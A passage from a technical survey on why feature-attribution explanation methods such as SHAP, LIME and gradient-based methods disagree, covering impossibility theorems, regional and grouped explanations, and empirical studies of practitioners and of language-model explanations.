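Both kinds of masking are legitimate. An auditor who wants to know which inputs a lender's model uses needs marginal masking, because conditional masking can give a high score to a feature the model doesn't use if it is correlated with one the model does use. But marginal masking may test the model on combinations that never occur, such as the one-room house of 300 square metres. The model's behaviour on such inputs may be erratic and of no practical interest.

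### Splitting the data into regions

In the example, the treatments disagree about X₁ because its effect is positive when X₂ = 1 and negative when X₂ = −1. If one explains the cases with X₂ = 1 separately, and compares them only with each other, the model becomes 3X₁ + X₃ + 2X₄. With no interaction, X₁ scores 3 under all three treatments. In the region where X₂ = −1, the coefficient of X₁ is −3, and the treatments also agree.

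Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, developed a way to find such regions automatically. They worked with three methods that use marginal masking. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output as one feature takes each of its values, and it ignores interactions. SHAP divides each interaction among the features involved, while permutation importance counts it in full for each of them. The paper's version of permutation importance measures the change in the model's output, not the increase in its error. The algorithm grows a small decision tree in which each split uses the feature and threshold that most reduce the remaining interactions. It then explains the model separately in each final region.

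Disagreement can fall within a small region simply because the cases there resemble each other, which shrinks the scores and the gaps between them. To control for this, Laberge and colleagues compared their trees, which are designed to remove interactions, with random splits and with ordinary regression trees, which group cases with similar outputs. They tested 60 models (random forests and gradient-boosted trees) on six datasets. The ordinary trees shrank the scores the most, but the trees designed to remove interactions reduced disagreement significantly more. This is good evidence that interactions cause much of the disagreement in realistic models.

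One of the datasets records hourly bicycle rentals in 2011 and 2012. Permutation importance ranked "working day" second among the ten features, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. Every tree grown on this dataset made its first split between working and non-working days. The effect of the hour peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. So "working day" strongly affects the model's predictions, mainly by changing the effect of the hour.

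GRANITE extends the approach to disagreement caused by masking. On the bicycle data, Herbinger and colleagues measured how much of the original disagreement remained as they allowed more regions. The ranges below cover gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest.

| Cause of disagreement and type of score | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, effect on single predictions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
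| Interactions, importance for accuracy | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Masking, effect on single predictions | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Masking, importance for accuracy | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

These reductions are large, but they are reported without a comparison to random or ordinary splits, so some of the drop may simply reflect smaller scores.

Using regions makes the explanation longer, because the reader needs a description of the regions and a separate set of scores for each. Herbinger and colleagues also explained a neural network that uses eight joint angles to predict how far the tip of a simulated robot arm is from a target. GRANITE found eight regions, which meant 64 curves to look at. Removing only the interactions among three or more features, and leaving those between pairs, cut the number of regions to four. The method works best when a feature's effect changes abruptly,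 as it does between working and non-working days. An effect that varies smoothly may need many regions.

Splitting the data into regions also changes what the scores measure. In the region where X₂ = 1, X₂ is constant and scores zero, even though it determines the sign of X₁'s effect. Its influence is now reflected in how the region is defined, so a reader who looks only at the scores will miss it. Within the region where X₃ = 1, marginal and conditional masking both give X₄ = 1 a score of 0, whereas marginal masking gave it a score of 2 over the whole dataset. The model is the same, but X₄ = 1 is now compared with cases whose average X₄ is 1 instead of 0.

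### Grouping features

The alternative is to keep the data together and combine features. If X₁ and X₂ count as one feature in the example, the pair scores 3 however the method treats interactions, because the interaction is inside the group. Combining X₃ and X₄ also removes the disagreement about masking, and that pair scores 3 too.

Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that interactions between groups of features cause disagreement both among explanation methods and among faithfulness metrics. A team that tries to settle a disagreement between methods by measuring faithfulness may therefore find that the metrics disagree too. Without such interactions, a single explanation is best on all of these metrics. Laberge and Ahmad choose groups that reduce the disagreement, both in tabular data and in images, where a group is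 a set of pixel patches.

Grouping features makes the explanation coarser. A score of 3 for X₁ and X₂ together doesn't show that the effect of one reverses with the sign of the other. Laberge and Ahmad ask in their conference slides how one should interpret a group's contribution. If all the features are in one group, the methods all give the same number, the difference between the output and its average, which doesn't explain how the features produced that output.

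Groups of features are easier to interpret when they correspond to something familiar. Herbinger and colleagues divided the features in a diabetes dataset into demographics, body measurements and laboratory markers, then measured each group's importance within regions of the data. Over the whole dataset, body measurements were slightly more important than laboratory markers to a model that predicts how the disease progresses. Among patients with a low body mass index, laboratory markers were by far the most important group and body measurements were the least important.

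### When a disagreement is information

The three ranks of "working day" measure different quantities, so taking a vote or picking the middle one would be a mistake. Comparing them shows that the feature works through interactions, which no single rank shows. For this reason, Laberge and colleagues recommend reporting all three methods side by side when explaining a model over the whole dataset.

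Their further claim that the three methods are trustworthy only when they agree seems too strong. In the worked example, each of the scores 0, 1.5 and 3 for X₁ correctly answers a precise question, and the error would be to present one of them as *the* importance of X₁. Agreement inside a region is also limited evidence, because the algorithm chose the region to produce agreement, and the theorem guarantees agreement once the interactions are gone.

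Comparing methods is most informative when they differ in only one respect. Permutation importance has a conditional version that shuffles a feature only among similar cases, so any gap between the two must come from how they mask the feature. On the bicycle data, Herbinger and colleagues found that ordinary permutation importance ranked "working day" second, while the conditional version gave it no importance. The dataset also records the day of the week and whether it is a holiday, which together determine whether it is a working day. The model relies on the feature but could have been just as accurate without it. A developer deciding which data to collect would want to know both facts. If the methods had also treated interactions differently, it would have been impossible to tell from the gap alone which difference caused it.

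The theory doesn't account for all disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues attribute disagreement solely to interactions and masking, partly because they count only differences that come from those two choices. For example, the gradient and Gradient × Input disagree about 2a + b, which has no interactions, even if a and b are independent. They disagree because they use different units, a difference that Han and colleagues' framework covers.

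Both accounts also describe what methods would compute with unlimited data and computing time. In practice, LIME fits its linear model to a limited number of altered copies of the input, and Han and colleagues warn that it can overfit them. Two runs of LIME on the same prediction can therefore give different scores. This difference is sampling error and should shrink with more copies, but more copies will not make the scores of 0, 1.5 and 3 agree.

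## Mathematical limits on what any single method can show

Even with unlimited data and computing time, no single explanation can describe a complicated model everywhere. Han and colleagues prove this for explanations that approximate the model with a simpler one. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail to show how a model behaves even close to the input they explain.

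### No free lunch

Han and colleagues' theorem uses a distance between the model f and the class G of simple models:

d(f, G) = min_{g ∈ G} max_{x ∈ X} ℓ(f, g, x)

Here ℓ is the error of g at the input x, and X is the set of all possible inputs. The distance is therefore the largest error that the best simple model makes on any input. The theorem states that however accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G).

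The proof starts with the input where the explanation's error is largest. That error is at least d(f, G), because every simple model has an error at least that large somewhere. The new neighbourhood is then the straight line from the original input to this worst input.

For example, let f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 4, and let the simple models be straight lines. The best line is 4x − 2. Its largest error is 2, at x = 0, 2 and 4, so the distance is 2. Fitting an explanation very close to x = 1 gives the tangent, 2x − 1, which is off by at most 0.01 within 0.1 of x = 1 but by 9 at x = 4.

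If f is itself a simple model, the distance is zero and the theorem rules nothing out, since one explanation can then be right in every neighbourhood. The theorem is also limited because the second neighbourhood may extend anywhere in the input space, and someone who asks about x = 1 may not care about x = 4. The theorem does imply that "the best explanation" of a complicated model has no meaning until somebody specifies the neighbourhood. This is a reason to choose a method to suit the task, but not to run several methods on the same task.

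### The test decides the winner

Han and colleagues illustrated the theorem with models trained on the life-expectancy data and on 9,871 home-equity credit applications. The credit models predicted whether an applicant would keep up with payments. For 100 test cases from each dataset, they either set the features that a method ranked lowest to zero or added random noise to them. If those features are unimportant, the model's output should barely change.

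LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when the researchers set features to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the researchers added noise. The pattern was similar when they altered the top-ranked features instead, and it held across both datasets and several models.

The same split appears in a model so simple that the theorem doesn't apply. For 2a + b at a = 1, b = 5, the gradient ranks b lowest and Gradient × Input ranks a lowest. Setting b to zero changes the output by 5, while setting a to zero changes it by only 2, so Gradient × Input does better when the test sets the lowest-ranked feature to zero. But noise of a given size changes the output half as much when added to b as when added to a, so the gradient does better when the test adds noise. The experiment is therefore better evidence about tests than about the theorem.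 A team that measures faithfulness by deleting features favours methods that work by deleting features, and Han and colleagues warn that the choice of perturbation directly determines how well a method scores.

### Model recovery

Han and colleagues propose a rule called model recovery for narrowing the choice of method. If the model being explained belongs to the class of simple models used to explain it, the explanation should reproduce it exactly.

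With continuous inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass, while the other five methods fail because they multiply each weight by the input. Without that multiplication, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input would also pass, and Gradient × Input would become the plain gradient.

Methods that switch features off can also miss the effect of a continuous input. The function sin(πx) equals zero at both x = 0 and x = 1. A method that compares only those two points will assign x no effect, although the slope at x = 1 is −π.

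| Type of input | Example | Methods that satisfy the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Blood pressure | Gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, and the modified forms of Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input |
| Binary | Whether a word occurs in a text | LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion |
| Discrete, with more than two values | Number of bedrooms | None of the eight, so users would have to design a new method |

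The rule is only a sanity check. A method that recovers every linear model may still describe a neural network badly, and the user must still choose a neighbourhood. The rule also favours explanations that measure sensitivity over those that measure contributions. For example, it rules out the scores (2, 5) for the model 2a + b.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies two axioms, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output, if the baseline is a distribution). Linearity means that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.

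People often read a positive score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. The theorem shows why this is unsafe, and a model with one feature is enough to see the idea. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 1, and compare two models:

- f(x) = x, which rises steadily.
- g(x), which climbs from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and then falls at a slope of −2, so that it equals 1 at x = 1.

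Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method must give x a score of 1 in both. Yet increasing x from 1 to 1.1 raises f by 0.1 and lowers g by 0.2.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user sees the score of 1 and has to decide whether raising x would lower the output. Any rule the user follows gives the answer "yes" with some probability p, which is the same for both models because their scores are the same. The test's sensitivity, the chance of a "yes" when that is correct, is p. Its specificity, the chance of a "no" when that is correct, is 1 − p. The two add up to 1, which the user could also achieve by guessing at random.

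The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any complete and linear method, the guaranteed worst-case sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1. A test guaranteed to catch 90% of true cases can therefore have a guaranteed specificity of at most 10%. Linearity makes this extension possible because one can draw a separate curve like g for each feature and add the curves together, and the method has to score each curve separately.

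The argument needs a model class that contains functions like g, which behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions and neural networks both meet this requirement. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, since otherwise the function would have no room to change slope between the neighbourhood and the baseline. If the user knows that the model is linear, the problem disappears, because a score of 1 over a distance of 1 then implies a slope of 1.

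The theorem also applies to finding spurious features, which the model should not rely on, and to recourse, which means advising people how to get a better decision. But it is a worst-case result. It shows that misleading models exist, and training might rarely produce one. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight datasets and found that common attribution methods often did little better than random guessing.

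### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues instead propose defining the task precisely and then running the model many times. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a higher income would improve an applicant's score can try many increases within a realistic range and record the resulting scores. In one of their examples, about 20,000 evaluations are enough.

Suppose the developer wants to know in what share of such trials the score goes up. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 18,400 random trials are enough to estimate the share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and about 740 are enough for five points. The number of trials needed does not depend on the number of features. Running them takes seconds for a small model but could require a lot of computation for a very large one.

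Direct querying also has limits. Random trials measure how common a behaviour is, so they can miss a rare exception. The developer also has to know what to test for. A developer would have had little reason to test whether the newsgroup classifier depended on the word "Posting" before LIME highlighted it. Attribution methods can still suggest such questions, which direct tests can then answer.

### What the theorem rules out for pluralists

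If SHAP and Integrated Gradients use the same baseline, each method's scores add up to the same total, and so do the scores you get by averaging the two. The average also satisfies linearity, so the theorem applies to it just as it does to either method alone.

Comparing SHAP with Integrated Gradients doesn't help either. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build a model that receives the same scores from every complete and linear method with a given baseline. In the example above, both methods give x a score of 1 in g, but the matching scores don't indicate the direction of the effect. A team that cross-checks the methods could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

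The theorem doesn't cover combinations of methods with different baselines, or combinations that include LIME or the plain gradient, which isn't complete. These combinations may still fail to distinguish the two models. In the example, a second baseline may not help, because one can bend g further so that it matches f there too. Adding the gradient does help, because it measures something the complete methods leave out, the slope, which is 1 for f and −2 for g.

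### What axioms guarantee

SHAP and Integrated Gradients owe much of their reputation to their axioms. One of these, completeness, prevents a real fault in using gradients as scores, which is that they are near zero where a function has levelled off. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the output rises from 0 towards a ceiling of 1. At x = 1 it has reached 0.993, but the gradient there is only 0.034. A complete method gives x a score of 0.993.

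That score would mislead someone who hoped to raise the output by increasing x, since no increase could add more than 0.007. The gradient is the better guide for that purpose, because a score that satisfies completeness need not show how the output would change if the input changed.

The two axioms don't determine how to divide the total among the features. For x₁x₂² at x₁ = x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, SHAP gives each feature ½, while Integrated Gradients gives ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) traces such differences to the route each method takes from the baseline to the input. SHAP reveals each feature in a single step, while Integrated Gradients follows a gradual path that may pass through inputs that make no sense. The paper proposes a compromise, Reveal-IG, which reveals information about the features gradually and averages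 the model's behaviour over many altered inputs at each stage. Whether that route is better depends on the task, which isn't part of the axioms.

### Making the explanation more local

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) respond to the impossibility theorem in *VARSHAP* by changing the baseline. Because SHAP usually draws its replacement values from the whole dataset, altering the model far from an input can change that input's scores even if the model stays the same nearby. VARSHAP draws them from a small region around the input. It scores features by how much fixing their values reduces the variance of the output, and divides the reduction among them using the Shapley formula.

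VARSHAP's scores add up to a change in variance, not a change in output, so it isn't complete in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense and their theorem doesn't apply to it. It outperformed Kernel SHAP and LIME in Gajewski and colleagues' experiments. It can show that a feature matters near the input, but not whether raising the feature would help or hurt, which was the question in the example. For a linear model, the size of a feature's score is its squared weight times the variance of the replacement values, so weights of 1 and −1 give the same score.

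### Limits beyond complete and linear methods

The gradient's success in telling f from g also depends on the models being well behaved. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the functions the model might be, given the prediction and what the user already knows. An explanation rules some of these out. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining set of functions is less complex than the original set, meaning that it is less able to fit random labels.

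By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, because one can alter almost any function in a tiny region around the input to give it the required gradient there without changing its behaviour elsewhere. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even though its scores depend on the model's behaviour across much of the input space. A counterfactual example is also uninformative for such trees if it can be any input with a different outcome.

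These explanations become informative when the user knows more about the model. Gradients are informative if there is a limit on how steep the model can be and how fast its slope can change, and SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. A counterfactual is informative even for very complicated models if it is guaranteed to be the closest one, because then no smaller change would alter the decision. Search algorithms rarely provide that guarantee. A developer could also supply the missing knowledge by certifying that the gradient changes only slowly around the input.

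Günther and colleagues also claim, without proof, that uninformative explanations remain uninformative however many are combined. This would seriously undermine pluralism if it were always true, but it doesn't follow from their definition. Suppose the possible functions consist of two separate groups of very complicated functions and one group of simple ones. One explanation might rule out the first complicated group and another the second. Each leaves a complicated group, so neither reduces the complexity on its own, but together they leave only the simple functions. The claim is more plausible for several gradients of the same model, because one can make the same tiny alteration around each input.

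Their standard is also strict, because real networks are not arbitrary differentiable functions and a user may know more than the negative results assume. But it is lenient about what counts as informative. An explanation can qualify while revealing very little, since the definition doesn't measure how much the complexity falls.

### When one answer has to be several

Some results support giving more than one explanation. Fokkema et al. (2023) prove that no single attribution method can always be both robust and recourse-sensitive. A recourse-sensitive method points to a change that would improve the outcome whenever such a change is achievable. They give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and the result also covers counterfactual explanations.

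A simple example shows why a score can't always be both useful and robust. Suppose a system approves anyone whose x is at least 1 or at most −1, and people can change x by up to 1. Someone at 0.1 can succeed only by increasing x, and someone at −0.1 only by decreasing it. A useful score must be positive for the first person and negative for the second, however close to zero the two are. It has to jump at zero, so it can't be robust there. One solution Fokkema et al. discuss is to let the method return a set of attributions, so that a person near zero would see both directions. This supports giving several explanations, but a single method could produce them all.

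In other cases, the uncertainty comes from which model one happens to explain. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider strongly correlated features, such as an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio. They prove that no ranking of such features can at once reflect the model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and rank every pair of features. (They call the last property completeness, which here is unrelated to scores adding up.) The proof relies on the Rashomon set, the collection of models that predict about equally well. If two features are interchangeable, some models in the set rely more on one and some on the other, so a ranking that reflects each model must change from model to model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

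Running a second explanation method on the same model can't remove this instability. Caraker and colleagues train at least 25 models, average their SHAP scores and report a tie when the features are interchangeable. The average is a better guide to what the data support, but it doesn't describe any particular model. An applicant refused credit by one of these models would still need an explanation of that model.

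## How often methods disagree in practice, and how practitioners respond

Correctly computed explanations can disagree, but the mathematics doesn't show how often they do on real data or how people respond. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied both questions in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed data scientists, measured agreement among six methods on four datasets, and then showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on.

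### What practitioners count as disagreement

The interviewees were 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States. All of them used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients in their daily work, and 16 had more than two years' experience with explanation tools. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement between methods.

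The practitioners paid little attention to differences in the scores themselves, and all but one thought that scores from different methods weren't directly comparable. But they expected the methods to lead to the same conclusions. Twenty-one counted a difference in the set of top features as a disagreement, and they usually looked at the top five to ten. Nineteen counted a difference in a feature's sign, 18 a difference in the order of the top features, and 16 a difference in the relative order of particular features they cared about. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Another often checked whether salary mattered more than credit score.

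The respondents regularly worked with explanation tools and were describing their own habits, so 22 out of 25 is weak evidence of what people who train models do in general.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Four of them compare the k features with the largest scores, ignoring signs when ranking. The other two compare the order of any chosen set of features. As an invented example, suppose two methods explain a lender's decision using five features:

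| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.5 (1st) | +2.0 (1st) |
| Debt | −0.4 (2nd) | −0.8 (4th) |
| Age | +0.3 (3rd) | −1.1 (3rd) |
| Savings | +0.2 (4th) | +0.5 (5th) |
| Years in job | +0.1 (5th) | +1.6 (2nd) |

With k = 4, the top features are income, debt, age and savings for method A, and income, years in job, age and debt for method B. The last column below gives the average value for two random rankings with random signs, and is not part of Krishna and colleagues' framework.

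| Measure | Definition | Example | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both methods include | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both include at the same rank | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both include at the same rank and with the same sign | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order) | 0.3 | 0 |
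| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Three of the top four features are the same, which gives a feature agreement of 0.75. This is slightly worse than chance, because any two selections of four features out of five share at least three. Rank agreement has a much lower chance level, 1 divided by the number of features. A value of 0.5 can therefore indicate poor agreement on one measure and good agreement on another.

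All six measures compare explanations only with each other, so when two methods conflict, the measures give no indication of which one is right.

### Results by type of data and model

Krishna and colleagues tested six explanation methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP. Two of the datasets were tabular. One covered 4,937 defendants, with seven features each, and the models predicted whether the COMPAS tool would rate a defendant as high risk. The other, German Credit, covered 1,000 loan applicants, with 20 features each. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network on each dataset. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network for text, to sort AG News sentences by topic. For images, they used ResNet-18, a network trained on ImageNet to recognise 1,000 kinds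 of object.

| Data | Closest agreement | Strongest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Gradient with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients | Gradient or SmoothGrad with either of the other two gradient-based methods |
| German Credit | Mostly the same pairs | Mostly the same pairs, with less agreement overall |
| AG News | Gradient-based methods with each other | Gradient-based methods with LIME and especially Kernel SHAP |
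| ImageNet | LIME with Kernel SHAP | Gradient-based methods with each other |

Sampling error probably explains little of this disagreement. The researchers ran each method until further samples hardly changed its scores, and they could calculate the Shapley values exactly for the COMPAS data because it has only seven features.

The COMPAS pattern matches Han and colleagues' two families, whose scores are in different units. Eight of the 15 possible pairs contain one method from each family. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that agreement between the gradient and Kernel SHAP, for example, would be stranger than disagreement. It recommends checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features before drawing conclusions from a conflict. Still, some of the conflicts were severe. For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative rank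 correlations for several defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other.

On both tabular datasets, methods disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about the logistic regression. Disagreement was similar for the random forest and the boosted trees, to which the researchers could apply only LIME and Kernel SHAP. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity, though two small datasets are weak evidence for this. The neural network was as accurate as the logistic regression on COMPAS (84%) and less accurate on German Credit (70% against 74%), so a team could have avoided some of the disagreement without losing accuracy by using the simpler model, as Rudin would recommend.

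The lower agreement on German Credit is harder to interpret because, as Krishna and colleagues note, more features allow more possible rankings. By chance alone, rank agreement would average 0.14 with seven features and 0.05 with 20.

For text, the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average AG News text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, though random rankings of a 44-word text would average only about 0.02. The gradient and Gradient × Input shared 61% of their top words, compared with 25% by chance. So the methods picked some of the same words, but most pairs agreed far too little to be treated as interchangeable.

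On images the pattern reversed. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. But LIME and Kernel SHAP scored large regions outlined by the dataset's annotators, while the gradient-based methods scored individual pixels. Agreeing on the order of a few regions is much easier than agreeing on the order of tens of thousands of pixels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the methods from the effect of feature size. Adding up the gradient-based scores within the same regions would have allowed a fairer comparison.

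### Language models

Most language models are now transformers, which use attention. In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) applied four of the six measures to two transformers that summarise news articles. They compared attention, LIME, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values) on 500 articles per model, combining word scores into sentence scores.

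A method that usually agrees with others on one task may not do so on another. On BBC articles, attention had a rank correlation of 0.64 with DeepLIFT but only 0.1 with LIME. LIME put 54% of sentence pairs in the same order as attention did, barely above the 50% expected by chance. LIME was the outlier here, but in Krishna and colleagues' experiment on news, it agreed with the other methods better than Kernel SHAP did.

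Aswani and Shetty also found less agreement on longer articles. Attention and DeepLIFT shared 75% of their top 11 sentences on the BBC articles, which averaged 431 words, and 60% on CNN and Daily Mail articles, which averaged 760. But if a sentence has about 20 words, chance overlap would be roughly 51% for the shorter articles and 29% for the longer ones. Relative to chance, the methods agreed at least as well on the longer articles. As a remedy, Aswani and Shetty propose splitting an article into groups of related sentences and explaining each group separately. This increased agreement, but some increase is likely by chance with fewer sentences to choose from.

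Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for biases that might cause such conflicts. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, to classify meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of commas and full stops. The labels were also random, so there was nothing to learn. Over many sequences, each position should have received the top score about equally often, but on ModernBERT the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients was more balanced across positions but favoured full stops over commas.

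On both these sequences and real sentences, the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased. This is not enough to justify trusting the majority, because the link partly follows from how bias was measured, at least for the random sequences. There, Kamp and colleagues measured bias as distance from an even spread, so if most methods are close to an even spread, the one furthest from it will also be furthest from the rest. An unbiased method would be the outlier if most methods had the same bias.

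*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar contrast in a sentiment task. Integrated Gradients highlighted words that express sentiment, while attention rollout, which combines attention weights across a model's layers, often highlighted structural words. The paper calls Integrated Gradients the most reliable method it tested because its results were stable and intuitive. An intuitive explanation is plausible to people, but the model might still have relied on the structural words.

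People can also ask a language model to explain its own answer. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested models on deciding whether two database records described the same thing, and compared the feature attributions and counterfactuals they gave. For ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama-3.1, the counterfactuals often changed features other than those with the highest attribution scores. The two kinds of explanation were more consistent for Claude-4.6. Low overlap doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong, because changing a less important feature may be enough to reverse a decision.

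### Models that combine text and images

Disagreement is harder to measure when a model takes several kinds of input. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on models that process a document's text, layout and image together. They had to choose a separate baseline for each kind of input and decide whether to score words or parts of words, and pixels or patches. Each choice affects the explanations, so two teams could measure different levels of disagreement between the same methods on the same model.

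A model's account of itself can also conflict with its behaviour. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) studies ten vision-language models, which take both images and text, and compares the evidence each model said it had used with the evidence that was enough to reproduce its answer. For all eight open-weight models, the stated evidence matched the benchmark's annotation more often than the evidence that reproduced the answer did. For GPT-5.6 Terra, both matched the annotation every time.

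Methods can agree much more closely when they are used to compare whole models. *VTK-Bench* (2026) uses two attribution scores to estimate how much vision-language models rely on the image, the text and prior knowledge. The two scores ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.96, so someone choosing between models might reach the same decision with either. Two methods that agree about which model relies most on images can still disagree about which part of an image mattered for a particular answer.

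### Whether disagreement is a warning sign

Disagreement might still be useful if it indicated another problem. Silva (2025), in *Visual Analytics for Guiding Feature Attribution Method Selection*, reports three case studies covering seven tabular datasets. One found no correlation between disagreement and two measures of explanation quality. Another found that models performed significantly worse on the cases where methods disagreed most than on those where they agreed most. A further study of two education datasets found a strong correlation between disagreement and worse model performance.

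If this holds more widely, a conflict between methods would be a reason to double-check the prediction, though it wouldn't show which explanation is better. The evidence so far is limited to tabular data, and Silva is still testing more models and datasets.

### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues recruited 25 people for a follow-up study, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each saw five pairs of explanations for predictions by the COMPAS neural network, labelled with the names of the methods. In 68% of responses, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant whose two rankings correlated most strongly, so explanations for a typical defendant would probably have disagreed even more.

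Participants who saw any disagreement answered "it depends" 38% of the time and otherwise chose one of the explanations. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons were about a method's theory or publication date, another third were that an explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data.

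None of these reasons shows that an explanation is faithful to the model. But the participants were looking at bar charts and couldn't run the model, so they had few ways to test faithfulness. One participant said, as the mathematics supports, that the choice depends on whether one wants to compare with a baseline or describe the model's immediate local behaviour.

The best-known figure from the study is that 86% of responses (12 of 14) showed no principled way of resolving disagreements. It comes from a question about everyday work. Twenty of the 25 participants had used explanation methods in their work, and one of those declined to answer. Of the remaining 19, 14 had encountered disagreement. Seven of these 14 relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no way to resolve disagreements, and two used measures such as fidelity.

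Even if the 14 had been a random sample of practitioners, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 96%. The finding is good evidence that arbitrary choices are common among people like these, but it gives only a rough estimate of the rate. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, the researchers say only that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics".

### How users choose and check their methods

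Moshkovitz and colleagues more recently surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanation methods, 24 of them academics. Respondents answered questions about one recent project and could give several answers to each question.

| Question | Answer | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you choose the method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 18 |
| | Popular | 16 |
| | Backed by rigorous research and testing | 10 |
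| | Friendly interface for end users | 8 |
| How did you check that the explanations were correct? | Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 |
| | Ran sanity checks suited to the subject | 13 |
| | Used a quantitative measure | 12 |
| | Ran a user study | 4 |
| | Did not check | 8 |
| What difficulties did you have? | Did not know how to check quality | 15 |
| | Did not know how to set the method's parameters | 9 |
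| | Did not know which method to choose | 8 |

Like Krishna and colleagues' participants, the respondents chose methods for convenience or reputation more often than for evidence that the methods work. Those who checked their explanations most often compared them with expert knowledge, which mainly tests whether the explanations are plausible. Five of the eight who did not check assumed that the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

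Even so, 26 of the 34 said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. They also caution that earlier researchers found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

The survey also gives some indication of how common it is to use several methods. Respondents named an average of 1.7 types of post-hoc explanation per project, counting all feature attributions as one type. The 24 who used feature attribution mentioned 16 different methods between them. These figures don't measure whether anyone applied two methods to the same prediction or compared the results, so they can't confirm the interview finding that nearly everyone does.

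### One method per paper in genomics

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, searched the abstracts of papers published between 2010 and 2025 for terms related to explanation, genetics and machine learning. They found 3,575 papers and used a language model to identify which explanation methods each paper used and how its authors checked the results. One of the researchers reviewed the model's output for a random sample of 100 papers and agreed with it 98% of the time.

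In 86% of the papers, the authors used only one explanation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection, such as checking whether the highlighted regions matched known biology, and fewer than 3% included laboratory experiments to test the explanations. Most papers reported one to three successful examples, typically without saying whether the authors had examined others or any had failed.

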